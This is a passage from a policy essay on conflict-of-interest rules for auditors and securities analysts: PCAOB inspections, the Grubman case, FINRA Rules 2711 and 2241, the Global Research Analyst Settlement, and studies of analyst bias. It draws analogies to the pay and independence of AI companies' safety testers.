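Auditors also try to predict which audits inspectors will choose. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former auditor, said that firms send "an army of people" to review the files of clients likely to attract an inspection (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). From 2015, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of coming inspections and improved its files on those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. The scandal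 suggests that firms fear inspections and that good results on inspected audits may be weak evidence of the quality of the others.

### An inspector under pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214 that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate official who decides what such bills may contain ruled the provision out. The board therefore keeps its legal powers, but the SEC approved a 9.4% cut to its 2026 budget, as reported in Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*.

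The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Under its new five-year plan, the board intends to overhaul inspections and concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. This focus could leave a careless audit unpunished if the accounts happened to be right.

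PCAOB staff have suggested basing inspections on each firm's own quality controls. Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) explains that inspectors could then review fewer individual audits at lower-risk firms and rely partly on those firms' own tests. This would save money but make inspectors depend more on evidence from the firms they inspect. The board has not adopted the idea.

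In a May speech, *Looking to the Future*, PCAOB board member George Botic urged caution. He argued that auditors work more carefully when they believe an inspector may read their files, and that many firms penalize partners financially for bad findings. He accepted that it might be impossible to isolate the effect of inspections in the data. Critics reply that anxious partners do unnecessary work to avoid a finding, which Botic takes as further evidence that inspections change behaviour. Both could be right if some of the extra work improves the audit and some improves only the paperwork.

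In August, the PCAOB published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Better audits could explain the improvement, but so could more lenient inspectors or firms getting better at preparing for inspections. The engineering colleges in Gujarat avoided much of this problem by choosing readings to check at random and arriving unannounced.

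## Rules separating analysts' pay from investment banking

Regulators tried to cut the links inside each bank between its deals and its analysts' ratings, because they could not separate analysts from their employers as the Gujarat researchers had separated auditors from factories. Some banks had deliberately created those links before 2002.

### How banking revenue reached analysts

Credit Suisse First Boston paid many of its analysts by the deal, according to a complaint the SEC filed in 2003. Analysts outside the technology group could receive up to 3% of the bank's net revenue from a deal, capped at $250,000. An analyst who helped win a deal that earned the bank $5 million could make $150,000 from it.

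The technology group, run by the banker Frank Quattrone, paid far more. Half of the bank's revenue from technology deals, after some expenses, went into the group's bonus pool. A senior analyst with a salary of $100,000 to $250,000 might receive a bonus of $5 million to $10 million. Quattrone and two other heads of banking departments made the final decision on each bonus.

Bankers also took part in analysts' annual reviews. On one form, they graded an analyst's help in finding a deal, carrying it out and following it up. An analyst whose harsh rating had lost the bankers a client could expect low grades on all three.

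Analysts joined bankers at "pitches", the meetings where banks compete for a company's business. Some of the bank's pitch books all but promised good ratings. The one for Numerical Technologies discussed research under the heading "Easy Decision...Strong Buy". The bank won the business, but the analyst then planned to rate the shares "buy", one step lower. The company complained to a banker, who persuaded the analyst to raise the rating to "strong buy". The analyst later said this went against his or her better judgement. Another analyst complained in an email of "unwritten rules", such as saying nothing about a company if he had nothing positive to say.

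### Jack Grubman's telecoms ratings

Jack Grubman was the leading telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. The SEC alleged that Salomon earned more than $790 million in banking fees from companies he covered between 1999 and 2001, and paid him more than $48 million. In 2000, the bankers ranked him first among Salomon's analysts, while the brokers who dealt with private investors ranked him last and hundreds of them wrote negative evaluations. Grubman told a correspondent that he never worried much about his review, and mentioned the $400 million in banking revenue credited to him.

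On 18 April 2001, the telecoms company Winstar filed for bankruptcy. Grubman told colleagues that six similar companies "must not remain buys". Salomon's head of investment banking called and told him not to downgrade them, because downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman cut his target prices but kept advising investors to buy all six. He made his first downgrade two months later, moving one company to "neutral", and left two at "buy" until November. In June, he reminded Salomon's head of US research that he had wanted to downgrade the bank's clients months earlier but "got huge pushback from banking".

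This was corruption rather than unconscious bias, since Grubman's emails show that he thought the ratings were wrong. He also had an inducement that a rule about bonuses would not have covered. In 1999, Citigroup's co-chief executive, Sanford Weill, who sat on AT&T's board, asked him to take a "fresh look" at the company. Grubman upgraded it while seeking Weill's help to get his own children into a selective preschool, and later said privately that this was why.

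Grubman settled without admitting or denying the charges. He agreed to pay $15 million and accepted a permanent ban from working for a broker or investment adviser, according to the SEC's summary.

### The rules from 2002 to 2015

Section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC, or the industry bodies it supervises, to write rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. According to the text published by GovInfo, the rules had to restrict bankers' approval of research before publication and leave analysts' supervision and pay reviews to people outside investment banking. Congress let analysts receive pay based on banking revenue but required them to disclose it, whether the revenue came from the company they were rating or from banking in general, according to the part of the section reproduced by Justia.

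The SEC added Regulation Analyst Certification in 2003. Robert Cook, chief executive of the brokers' regulator FINRA, explains in *Time to Move On* that the rule requires analysts to vouch for their research and confirm that nobody has paid them for specific recommendations. Grubman would have had to sign a false statement about the six telecoms companies, though an analyst who sincerely held biased views could sign the same statement honestly.

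The NASD, which then regulated brokers, had introduced Rule 2711 in 2002. The SEC approved changes in July 2003 to make it fully comply with section 501, according to FindLaw's *Amendments to NASD and NYSE Analyst Standards Rules*. The rule set detailed limits on analysts' pay, supervision and trading.

The Global Research Analyst Settlement bound only the banks that signed it, ten in 2003 and two more in 2004. Its terms, set out in State of Maine's *Addendum A*, were stricter than Rule 2711 in several ways. Research and banking departments had to be physically separate, and research had to have its own legal and compliance staff. Each bank had to hire an outside monitor to review its compliance after 18 months. For five years, each bank also had to buy research from at least three independent firms and offer it to customers free.

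The NASD became part of FINRA in 2007, and FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. The new rule kept most of the old limits but left more details to each bank's written policies. Cook says Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms besides the surviving settlement banks. Firms that do very little investment banking are exempt from some requirements, including the pay committee described below, but they still may not pay analysts for deals.

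### Who sets an analyst's pay

FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports* and *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* have nearly identical pay provisions. The settlement's terms differed from both.

| | Rules 2711 and 2241 | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The bank, without its investment bankers | Research managers and senior management, without investment bankers |
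| Barred factors | Particular deals and the analyst's contribution to investment banking | Any direct or indirect link to investment banking revenue or results |
| Required factors | Productivity, quality of research, how recommended shares performed, and ratings from clients, sales staff and peers outside banking | Measurable quality and accuracy, for a significant part of a lead analyst's pay |
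| Yearly review | A committee without bankers, reporting to the board, approves each lead analyst's pay | The parent company's compensation committee, or a similar independent group, checks the process |
| Records | The basis for each lead analyst's pay | Criteria written in advance, and the basis for each decision about lead analysts and research managers |

Banks can measure an analyst's accuracy because share prices soon show how the recommendations turned out. An AI company would find this part of the rules hard to copy because a judgment about an AI model's safety may go untested for years.

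None of the rules in either column bars pay based on trading commissions. An enthusiastic report can lead clients to buy shares through the bank, so analysts may still gain from being too optimistic even if they never help with a deal.

### Firm-wide profits and shares in the bank

The rules also allow banks to base analysts' pay on the results of the whole firm. Addendum A expressly allowed this in the same clause that banned pay based on investment banking results. Rules 2711 and 2241 do not ban it.

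The settlement prohibited basing analysts' pay on the investment banking division's total revenue, an arrangement that falls between firm-wide pay and a bonus for a particular deal. Rule 2241 bars paying analysts for their own contributions to investment banking, but apparently lets their bonuses rise and fall with the division's revenue. It requires research reports to disclose any pay based partly on the bank's investment banking revenue, and that requirement would make little sense if all such pay were illegal.

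Tying analysts' pay to firm-wide revenue greatly weakens their financial interest in any one deal. Credit Suisse First Boston earned about $3.7 billion from investment banking in 2000, or 30% of its revenue, so its total revenue was about $12.3 billion. A deal that brought in $10 million would have increased that total by less than 0.1%. If an analyst had a $1 million bonus that rose in line with total revenue, the deal would have added about $800 to it. Under the bank's deal-by-deal scheme, the analyst could have received $250,000 for the same deal.

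Safety staff would not get the same protection, because their findings can affect a large part of their employer's income. If a finding cut an AI company's profits by 20%, a tester whose $1 million bonus was proportional to profits would lose $200,000, almost as much as the deal bonus that regulators banned. An AI company could therefore copy the analysts' pay rules exactly and still leave most of its testers' conflict of interest in place.

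The same problem applies to shares. The trading limits in Rules 2711 and 2241 cover shares in the companies an analyst covers and others in the same line of business. Neither these limits nor Addendum A stops analysts from owning shares in their own bank. This matters little at a large bank, because one rating can hardly move the bank's share price, but a great deal at an AI company whose value depends on its next model.

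### Supervision, conversations and retaliation

Rule 2711, Rule 2241 and the settlement bar investment bankers from supervising analysts. The settlement and Rule 2241 also bar bankers from setting the research department's budget. Otherwise, bankers with no say over an analyst's bonus could still threaten to shrink the whole department.

Under Rule 2711, bankers could check a draft report for factual errors if a legal or compliance officer relayed their comments, received a copy of them or sat in on the conversation. Rule 2241 ended bankers' access to drafts, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) explains.

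The settlement controlled conversations far more tightly, banning all communication between research and investment banking about their work, apart from a list of exceptions. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a possible deal had to ask through research management or with a legal or compliance officer present, a practice called chaperoning. The call that stopped Grubman's downgrades would have broken this rule.

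One exception covered the committees that decide whether a bank should take on a deal. An analyst could give such a committee an opinion with the bankers in the room, but also had to have a chance to speak without them. An AI company deciding whether to release a model could likewise give its testers a chance to speak without the product team present.

Rule 2711 banned bankers from retaliating against an analyst for an unfavourable report. Rule 2241 extends the ban to all the bank's employees, including the chief executive and the head of trading. Safety staff would need the wider ban, because delaying a model can upset people throughout a company. The pay records could help to enforce it, since a manager who cuts an analyst's bonus after a harsh report must be able to show another documented reason.

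### Analysts' own trading

Unlike auditors, who may not own shares in their clients, analysts may own shares in the companies they rate, but they must disclose the holding. The rules mainly limit when analysts trade. Rule 2711 generally barred an analyst from buying or selling a company's shares from 30 days before publishing a report on it until five days afterwards. Rule 2241 replaced this fixed period with a requirement that each bank make sure its analysts don't profit from knowing what a report will say before its readers can act on it.

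Both rules ban analysts from trading against their latest recommendation, except in financial hardship. This stops an analyst from telling the public to buy while quietly selling. But an analyst who already owns the shares and rates them "buy" must keep them, and so still benefits if the price rises. Banks can avoid this by forbidding analysts to own shares in any company they cover. Rule 2241 makes this policy easier to introduce, because it lets analysts sell their existing holdings under an approved plan, whatever their current ratings.

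Analysts also may not receive shares before a company's stock market listing if the company is in the industry they cover.

### What the banks paid

Published totals for the settlement differ because the list of banks changed. The provisional agreement of December 2002 came to $1,435 million, including $80 million from Deutsche Bank, according to figures reproduced by Global Policy Forum. By April 2003, Deutsche Bank had left and Piper Jaffray had joined, owing $32.5 million. The final total for the ten banks was therefore $1,387.5 million, as given in the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Both totals round to the commonly cited $1.4 billion.

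Deutsche Bank settled in August 2004 for $87.5 million, including a $7.5 million penalty for handing over emails late. Thomas Weisel Partners settled the same day for $12.5 million, according to NASAA's *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004). All twelve firms' settlements totaled $1,487.5 million, not counting what Grubman and Henry Blodget paid personally.

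Only $487.5 million of the ten banks' total was penalties, including the $100 million Merrill Lynch had already agreed to pay in 2002. The banks also gave up $387.5 million in gains and paid $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon paid the most, $400 million, about half of what it had earned from the companies Grubman covered.

### The end of the settlement's terms

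Under Addendum A, any new SEC-approved rule written to replace one of its terms would supersede that term. The parties expected that after five years the SEC would agree to change any remaining terms unless it thought the change would harm the public interest. In 2010, a court removed or modified some terms but left in place the ban on bankers' input into analysts' pay, as the lawyer Cydney Posner noted at the time.

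The banks filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the settlement's remaining terms, partly because Rule 2241 now existed. The SEC consented on 5 December, saying in its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* release (2025) that the change was in the public interest. The federal court in New York then approved the change, according to Cook.

The banks' strongest argument was that the settlement prohibited harmless contact. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists some of their examples. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or pass on an investor's request to speak to the analyst. Competing firms outside the settlement did not face these restrictions.

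SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda also blamed the settlement for a fall in research on smaller companies, saying it was no coincidence that there had been much less research since 2004 (quoted in freewritings.law, 2025). The timing is weak evidence, because many other things changed over those two decades. Cook, who also wanted the terms to end, attributes the decline to several causes.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC when it revised the auditor rules in 2000, argued in the Wall Street Journal against ending the settlement's terms. According to Cook's reply, Levitt was particularly concerned about losing the chaperones. Rule 2241 requires barriers between analysts and bankers, but each bank designs its own. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) describes this as a move from uniform, court-imposed structures to policies fitted to each firm's business. A bank that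 wants more deals now has more say over which conversations with its analysts are harmless, much as accounting firms gained discretion over their own ties in 2020.

Levitt cited a 2014 case in which an analyst at a bank outside the settlement improperly helped the bank compete for a share offering. Cook replied that the settlement had not stopped analysts at several of the banks it covered from doing the same for that offering. He added that FINRA punished both groups under its own rules, and that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement.

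Those points show that the settlement was not sufficient and that FINRA could act without it. Chaperoning may still have deterred some calls from bankers, but nobody can count calls that were never made. Cook also runs FINRA, which wrote the replacement rule. He says little about pay, although ending the settlement removed the outright ban on linking analysts' bonuses to total investment banking revenue.

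FINRA may change Rule 2241 too. In 2025 it asked for comments on how its rules affect research, and Cook has since said that the review is continuing and that FINRA will hold a roundtable with member firms.

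## Did the analyst rules reduce bias?

Bias is easier to study in analysts than in auditors, because many analysts rate the same company at the same time and only some of them work for its bankers. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after the rules of 2002 and 2003. Most have found that analysts became less biased toward their banks' clients. The improvement was clearest at the twelve banks in the settlement, and one large study found little improvement at banks subject only to the industry's general rules.

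### How researchers measure bias

The simplest measure of analyst bias is the share of ratings that advise investors to buy. A very high share is suspicious, since a typical company cannot be a better investment than average. But the share can also rise because the economy is doing well, or because analysts stop covering companies they dislike instead of rating them poorly.

Comparing affiliated and unaffiliated analysts who rate the same company largely solves both problems but leaves a third. A company that plans to sell shares will probably choose a bank whose analyst already likes it, so the affiliated analyst could be unusually favourable even if nobody pressured them.

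Researchers can also compare an analyst's profit forecasts with the profits the company later reported, or calculate what investors would have earned by following the analyst's ratings. Profit forecasts are easy to check, so an analyst who wants to please a client has reason to be careful with them. Returns are closer to what investors care about, but luck affects them so much that a study needs many ratings to detect a moderate bias.

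### Ratings in the early 1990s

In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) studied listed American companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They took 436 ratings issued in the year before the sale by analysts at the bank leading it, and matched each with an unaffiliated analyst's rating of the same company issued within 60 days of it. On a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell), the lead banks' analysts averaged 1.74 and the unaffiliated analysts 2.10. The lead banks' analysts chose "sell" or "strong sell" less than 1% of the time, compared with almost 6% for the unaffiliated analysts.

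The two groups made nearly identical forecasts of the current year's profits. Lin and McNichols point out that the groups differed most on the opinions that are hardest to check against outcomes. A profit forecast can be checked against the actual figure within a year, but there is often no set date for checking a rating. A judgement that an AI model's safeguards are good enough is more like a rating than a profit forecast.

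Lead banks' analysts were already more favourable three years before the sale, by about 0.2 of a step on the five-point scale. The gap grew to about 0.5 in the last six months before the sale. The early gap suggests that some companies chose banks whose analysts already viewed them favourably. The later increase could mean that analysts were trying to win the business, but Lin and McNichols accept that it fits either explanation.

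Investors had partly allowed for the bias. A "hold" from the lead bank's analyst hurt the share price more than a "hold" from anyone else, presumably because investors suspected it meant "sell". Shares rated favourably by the lead banks' analysts did not return less than shares rated favourably by other analysts.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) found a larger problem among companies listing for the first time. They quote a Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, which stated as policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". They studied 391 companies that listed in 1990 and 1991 and received 214 buy ratings in their first year. The table shows average returns relative to companies of similar size.

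| Period | Recommended by the lead underwriter | Recommended by other banks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The first row suggests that underwriters recommended some shares because the price was falling and the client wanted help. The gap in the three-day reaction was not statistically significant, but the twelve-month gap of 18 percentage points was.

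Incompetent analysts at a few banks could have produced the same pattern, so Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 main banks, the other companies did better in the long run. Incompetence is therefore an unlikely explanation, though some banks may have won their clients by sincerely overrating them.

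The two studies may disagree about returns because new companies are harder to value than established ones. Lin and McNichols also stopped measuring returns when the analyst changed the rating or dropped the company, so they did not count any later losses against the analyst.

### The fall in buy ratings

The best-known study of the period after the boom, by Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006), covers January 1996 to June 2003. An early version used 438,000 ratings from 463 banks and brokers, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

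| Date | Buy ratings | Sell ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in 2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Middle of 2002 | 60% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

In the second half of 2002, Rule 2711 began to require every research report to state what percentages of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. The share of buy ratings fell by 15 percentage points in those six months, almost half of the total decline. It had already fallen 14 points before then, while share prices were falling. Lehavy attributed the decline partly to the weak economy and partly to the rule. Eliot Spitzer had also released the Merrill Lynch emails that April, so banks had reasons to look stricter even without a new rule.

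Changes in the rating scales make the figures still harder to interpret. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that many brokers replaced their five ratings with three after the reforms. Suppose an analyst rates 30 companies "strong buy", 40 "buy" and 30 "hold". Her bank then switches to "overweight", "neutral" and "underweight", and she moves the 40 "buy" companies to "neutral". Her favourable ratings fall from 70% to 30%, although she has not changed her mind about any company.

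The new disclosure was still useful to investors. Stocks rated "buy" by the brokers that issued the fewest buy ratings returned about half a percentage point a month more than stocks rated "buy" by the brokers that issued the most. A broker's past ratings help investors judge how much weight to give its buy ratings, unlike the bare disclosure of a conflict in the coin-jar experiments. An outside evaluator of AI models could similarly publish how often it had found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

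### The gap after the rules

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies and policies for Congress, reviewed ten before-and-after studies. It concluded in *Securities Research* (2012) that the reforms were associated with better recommendations, although other factors could have contributed. Six of the studies examined whether analysts had become less optimistic, and five found that they had. The sixth, by Leslie Boni, did not adjust for differences between analysts.

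Kadan and colleagues compared ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the first period, analysts whose employer had recently underwritten a company's shares ("affiliated" analysts) were more likely than others to recommend that company. That difference largely disappeared in the second period, but affiliated analysts were still reluctant to give the worst ratings, and an analyst can protect a client by choosing "hold" when "sell" would be right.

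Comparing analysts who rate the same companies removes much of the market crash's effect on ratings, since the crash affected every analyst's view of a company. But the crash also reduced the number of share sales, and a bank has less reason to flatter a company that isn't planning one. A fair test of the rules needs data from years when deals had recovered.

The rules had reduced bias by the end of 2007, according to two studies in GAO's review. Guan, Lu and Wong compared 1998–2001 with 2004–2007, treating 2002–2003 as a transition. After the reforms, analysts at the settlement banks gave fewer favourable ratings and more unfavourable ones than other analysts gave the same shares. Clarke, Khorana, Patel and Rau found that affiliated analysts issued fewer "strong buy" ratings than analysts at independent firms, which had no investment banking business. Either the banks had overcorrected or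 the independent firms had their own reasons for optimism, such as trading commissions.

Another test compares analysts' ratings with their own forecasts. If an analyst's profit forecasts imply that a share is worth $50 and it trades at $40, the analyst should normally recommend it. Using data from 1993 to May 2005, Barniv, Hope, Myring and Thomas found that before the reforms, analysts tended to give lower ratings to the shares that looked cheapest on their own forecasts. After the reforms, they tended to give those shares higher ratings.

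The analyst rules did not cause all of that change, because the relationship had begun to improve after October 2000, when the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving important information privately to favoured analysts. The researchers also had to assume that analysts valued companies the way their model did. An AI company could use a simpler version of this test by checking whether its testers' release recommendations follow from their own results. That would catch a tester who found a problem and played it down, but not one whose bias had affected the results.

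### The settlement banks compared with the rest

The most useful study for separating the settlement's effects from those of the general rules is *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), by Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller. They compared the twelve settlement banks with other banks from 1998 to 2009. They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had underwritten the shares or bonds of the company they rated or advised it on a merger, and measured how far each rating was from the company's median rating.

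At the settlement banks, affiliated analysts' extra optimism relative to other analysts fell by as much as 81%. At the other banks, affiliated analysts remained strongly biased, giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. The switch to three-tier rating scales did not explain these results.

Every bank in the comparison had to obey Rule 2711 or the New York Stock Exchange's very similar rule. Larocque concluded that these rules did little to reduce the influence of investment banking on research at large banks outside the settlement. Kadan and colleagues were more positive about the reforms as a whole, but their sample ended in 2004 and their measure of affiliation was narrower.

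The study cannot show which part of the settlement reduced bias, since the twelve banks faced large fines, terrible publicity and outside monitors as well as stricter limits on pay and conversations. Larocque and her co-authors think the banks had more to lose from publishing biased research after being punished for it. Regulators may also have chosen the banks with the worst records, where bias might have fallen anyway because extreme behaviour often becomes less extreme by itself. That is unlikely to explain a fall of up to 81%, because bias at the other banks was also strong and persisted.

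The bias that remained at the settlement banks just after 2003 seems to have come from analysts who already worked there. Their replacements showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. Old and new analysts at these banks worked under the same rules, so pay limits alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that changes in hiring, training or culture could explain it. If the same happened at an AI company, reforming safety staff's pay might take years to have its full effect.

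In 2012, GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether the settlement's remaining terms should become rules for every bank. The SEC agreed, but it later consented to ending those terms for the banks that had them. Larocque's evidence supports some of Arthur Levitt's worries about that decision, though it concerns Rule 2711 rather than the rule that replaced it in 2015. The decision also makes it possible to test whether the settlement's limits on pay and conversations were still restraining analysts. If they were, bias should grow at these banks compared with the others.

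### Punishment and inspection

Smaller penalties seem to matter too. *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* (Call, Sharp and Wong, 2019) examines ratings before and after regulators sanctioned a broker. The broker's analysts lowered their ratings, both in absolute terms and compared with other analysts covering the same companies. They also became more likely than others to downgrade a company after bad news.

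When a regulator punished a broker, analysts at unsanctioned competitors also became less optimistic. This is consistent with Larocque's finding about banks outside the settlement, because all analysts at those banks could have become more cautious while the ones with banking clients remained more favourable than the rest.

Regulators' evidence is weaker. FINRA and SEC staff told GAO that the reforms were working, citing the small number of enforcement cases and the minor faults that examiners found. FINRA and its predecessors carried out 791 routine examinations covering the analyst rules between 2005 and 2010 and found deficiencies in 309 of them. The share with deficiencies was about 35% in both 2005 and 2010. The yearly number with deficiencies fell from 79 to 23 because the number of examinations fell from 221 to 65.

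Most of these faults concerned disclosure or supervision, but some were more serious. At one settlement bank, the system meant to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers failed for nearly nine months. FINRA also punished three banks outside the settlement for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. These examinations tested whether banks followed procedures and did not test whether their ratings were honest.

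### The loosening of 2012

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act relaxed some of the rules in April 2012, which let researchers study the effects. It allowed analysts to join bankers in meetings with the managers of companies that were preparing to list and had annual revenue below $1 billion. Banks could also publish research on these companies sooner after the listing. The Act left the restrictions on analysts' pay in place.

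*The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field, Gustafson and Pisciotta, 2018) found that analysts whom the Act allowed to become more involved in IPOs began their coverage with more optimistic and less accurate forecasts. Share prices reacted less to their first reports, which suggests that investors trusted the reports less. Even so, people who bought shares after those reports lost over 3% of their investment, on average, by the company's next earnings announcement.

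The Act also let these companies disclose less to investors, which could have made their profits harder to forecast. That would explain inaccurate forecasts better than it explains optimistic ones. The study therefore gives a fairly strong reason to restrict contact as well as pay. Even without a bonus, analysts may learn what the bankers hope to hear or come to like the managers. Similarly, safety staff at an AI company who help plan a product's launch could come to share the product team's hopes for it.

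### The Toys R Us pitches

In 2010, the retailer Toys R Us and its private equity owners invited ten banks to compete for a role in a planned share offering. They asked each bank's analyst to present separately, to check whether the analyst agreed with the bankers about the company's value. The banks knew the answers would affect who got the work. In December 2014, FINRA fined the ten banks a total of $43.5 million for using analysts to solicit business and for offering favourable research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

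Toys R Us offered all ten banks a role in the sale but never went ahead with it. Seven of the ten had signed the settlement, but the chaperones and separate departments had not stopped analysts from trying to win a client's business. FINRA took more than four years to punish the banks. This is almost certainly the case behind the argument between Levitt and Cook over whether the settlement's terms were still needed.

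This could happen without a banker setting an analyst's bonus, because the request came from the client. An AI developer could similarly ask competing outside evaluators for their early impressions of a model before deciding which to hire.

### Pressure that the rules left in place

Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp surveyed 365 analysts for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). The analysts rated industry knowledge as the most important influence on their pay, but 44% said that success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions was very important. The question combined the two, so we can't tell from the answers how many banks still rewarded analysts for banking work. The rules did allow banks to reward optimism that brought in trading commissions.

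However, analysts in the survey also said that issuing a forecast or rating well below the consensus often improved their credibility with investors. Fund managers can reward such an analyst with votes in industry polls or with trading business. AI safety staff have few outside customers who could reward them for being strict.

State regulators, investors and academics told GAO that tying analysts' pay to firm-wide results still discouraged harsh ratings. One deal has little effect on bonuses at a large bank but can matter at a small one. Consumer and investor advocates added that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office.

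Hopes of a new job may also bias analysts' forecasts. Serafeim, Wu and a co-author (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and might later work for one. These analysts' first profit forecast of the year was more optimistic for a possible future employer than for other banks, and their last was more pessimistic. This pattern benefits the bank, which gets a favorable forecast early in the year and an easier target to beat at the end. Analysts who showed this pattern more strongly were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

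The pattern became stronger after the settlement. The researchers treat the settlement as a shock to analysts' career concerns, so limiting analysts' pay may have made future jobs more important to them. Safety researchers and outside evaluators move between a small number of AI companies, and a rule on pay would not stop them from thinking about their next employer.

### What the rules cost

Before the reforms, analysts who helped to win underwriting work could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not, according to Michaely and Womack. The settlement removed that reward by banning firms from linking analysts' pay to banking revenue. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, attributes to this ban the departure of many "all-stars", the analysts who win a yearly poll of fund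 managers by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. Their departure was a loss if they were good at analysing companies, though some, like Jack Grubman, had also been among those with the worst conflicts of interest.

Cook says a 2022 study by SEC staff confirmed that research on smaller companies had declined. The rules may have contributed, because banking fees had helped pay for that research. But trading commissions fell over the same period, which would have reduced research budgets anyway. Some of the lost coverage may have had little value to investors if banks had provided it mainly to win deals.

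The evidence is stronger that the reforms did not make research more useful overall. An official at one investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better. Four of the studies GAO reviewed measured how strongly share prices responded to ratings. Only one, by Michael Cliff, found a stronger response after the reforms. Kadan and colleagues found that favourable ratings had become more informative, as expected once analysts gave fewer of them. Neutral and unfavourable ratings became less informative, perhaps because some banks now issued them to balance the percentages of each rating they published.

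The results for profit forecasts are also mixed. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that analysts overestimated profits by less after the settlement. Guan and colleagues found that investment bank analysts' forecasts became less accurate compared with those of other analysts. Both can be true, because forecasts can become less biased and less accurate at the same time. An analyst who forecasts profits 10% too high half the time and 10% too low the rest is unbiased, but less accurate than one who always forecasts them 5% too high.

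Analysts may have lost accuracy because the new barriers cut them off from what the bankers knew. Such barriers would be a bigger problem for AI safety staff, who need to know how a model was trained and how the company plans to use it. Safety staff would lose less information if product managers were kept out of their pay reviews than if the two groups couldn't talk.

Whether the benefits justified these costs depends partly on how much harm biased ratings had done. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that conflicts made analysts more optimistic, especially during the boom, but that investors discounted their ratings accordingly. A share's performance in the year after an analyst changed its rating was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict. If this is right, prices already allowed for much of the bias that regulators set out to remove.

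Investors who took the ratings literally could still have lost money. GAO cites a study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, which found that individual investors lost money to institutions during the periods when analysts at the settlement banks allegedly misled the public. The institutions were apparently better at recognising insincere advice.

Private investors may still be at a disadvantage. Since the settlement, many analysts have named one of their buy-rated stocks a "top pick", which restores some of the detail that banks lost when they moved to three ratings. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* finds that top picks are more likely than other buys to be the bank's clients, but are also better investments on average. Bad top picks are more likely to reflect the analyst's strategic aims, and institutions can tell them from the good ones, but private investors cannot. Most readers of an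 AI company's safety report are in a similar position to private investors because they cannot run the tests themselves.

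## Taking equity out of safety staff's pay

Pay rules like those for analysts would leave AI testers with shares in their employer, so a company that wanted to remove that stake would have to change how it pays them. In 2024, Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed the simplest change, paying risk evaluators in cash.

### How AI companies pay safety staff

The leading AI developers offer equity to safety staff as well as to engineers. In a discussion of Scholl's proposal, one commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Someone earning $850,000 would therefore get about $283,000 in salary and $567,000 in equity.

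Rising valuations have since made existing equity worth far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses Anthropic's final prospectus and the $83 offer price to value the shares behind employees' options and share units at about $232.5 billion. About $85 billion of that is in share units that had not vested when trading began, an average of $16 million per employee.

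Even vested shares are hard to sell now. Most holders agreed to a "lock-up", a ban on selling that lasts until 17 May at the latest, 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November. Canelakes (2026) writes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year. Fore reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results.

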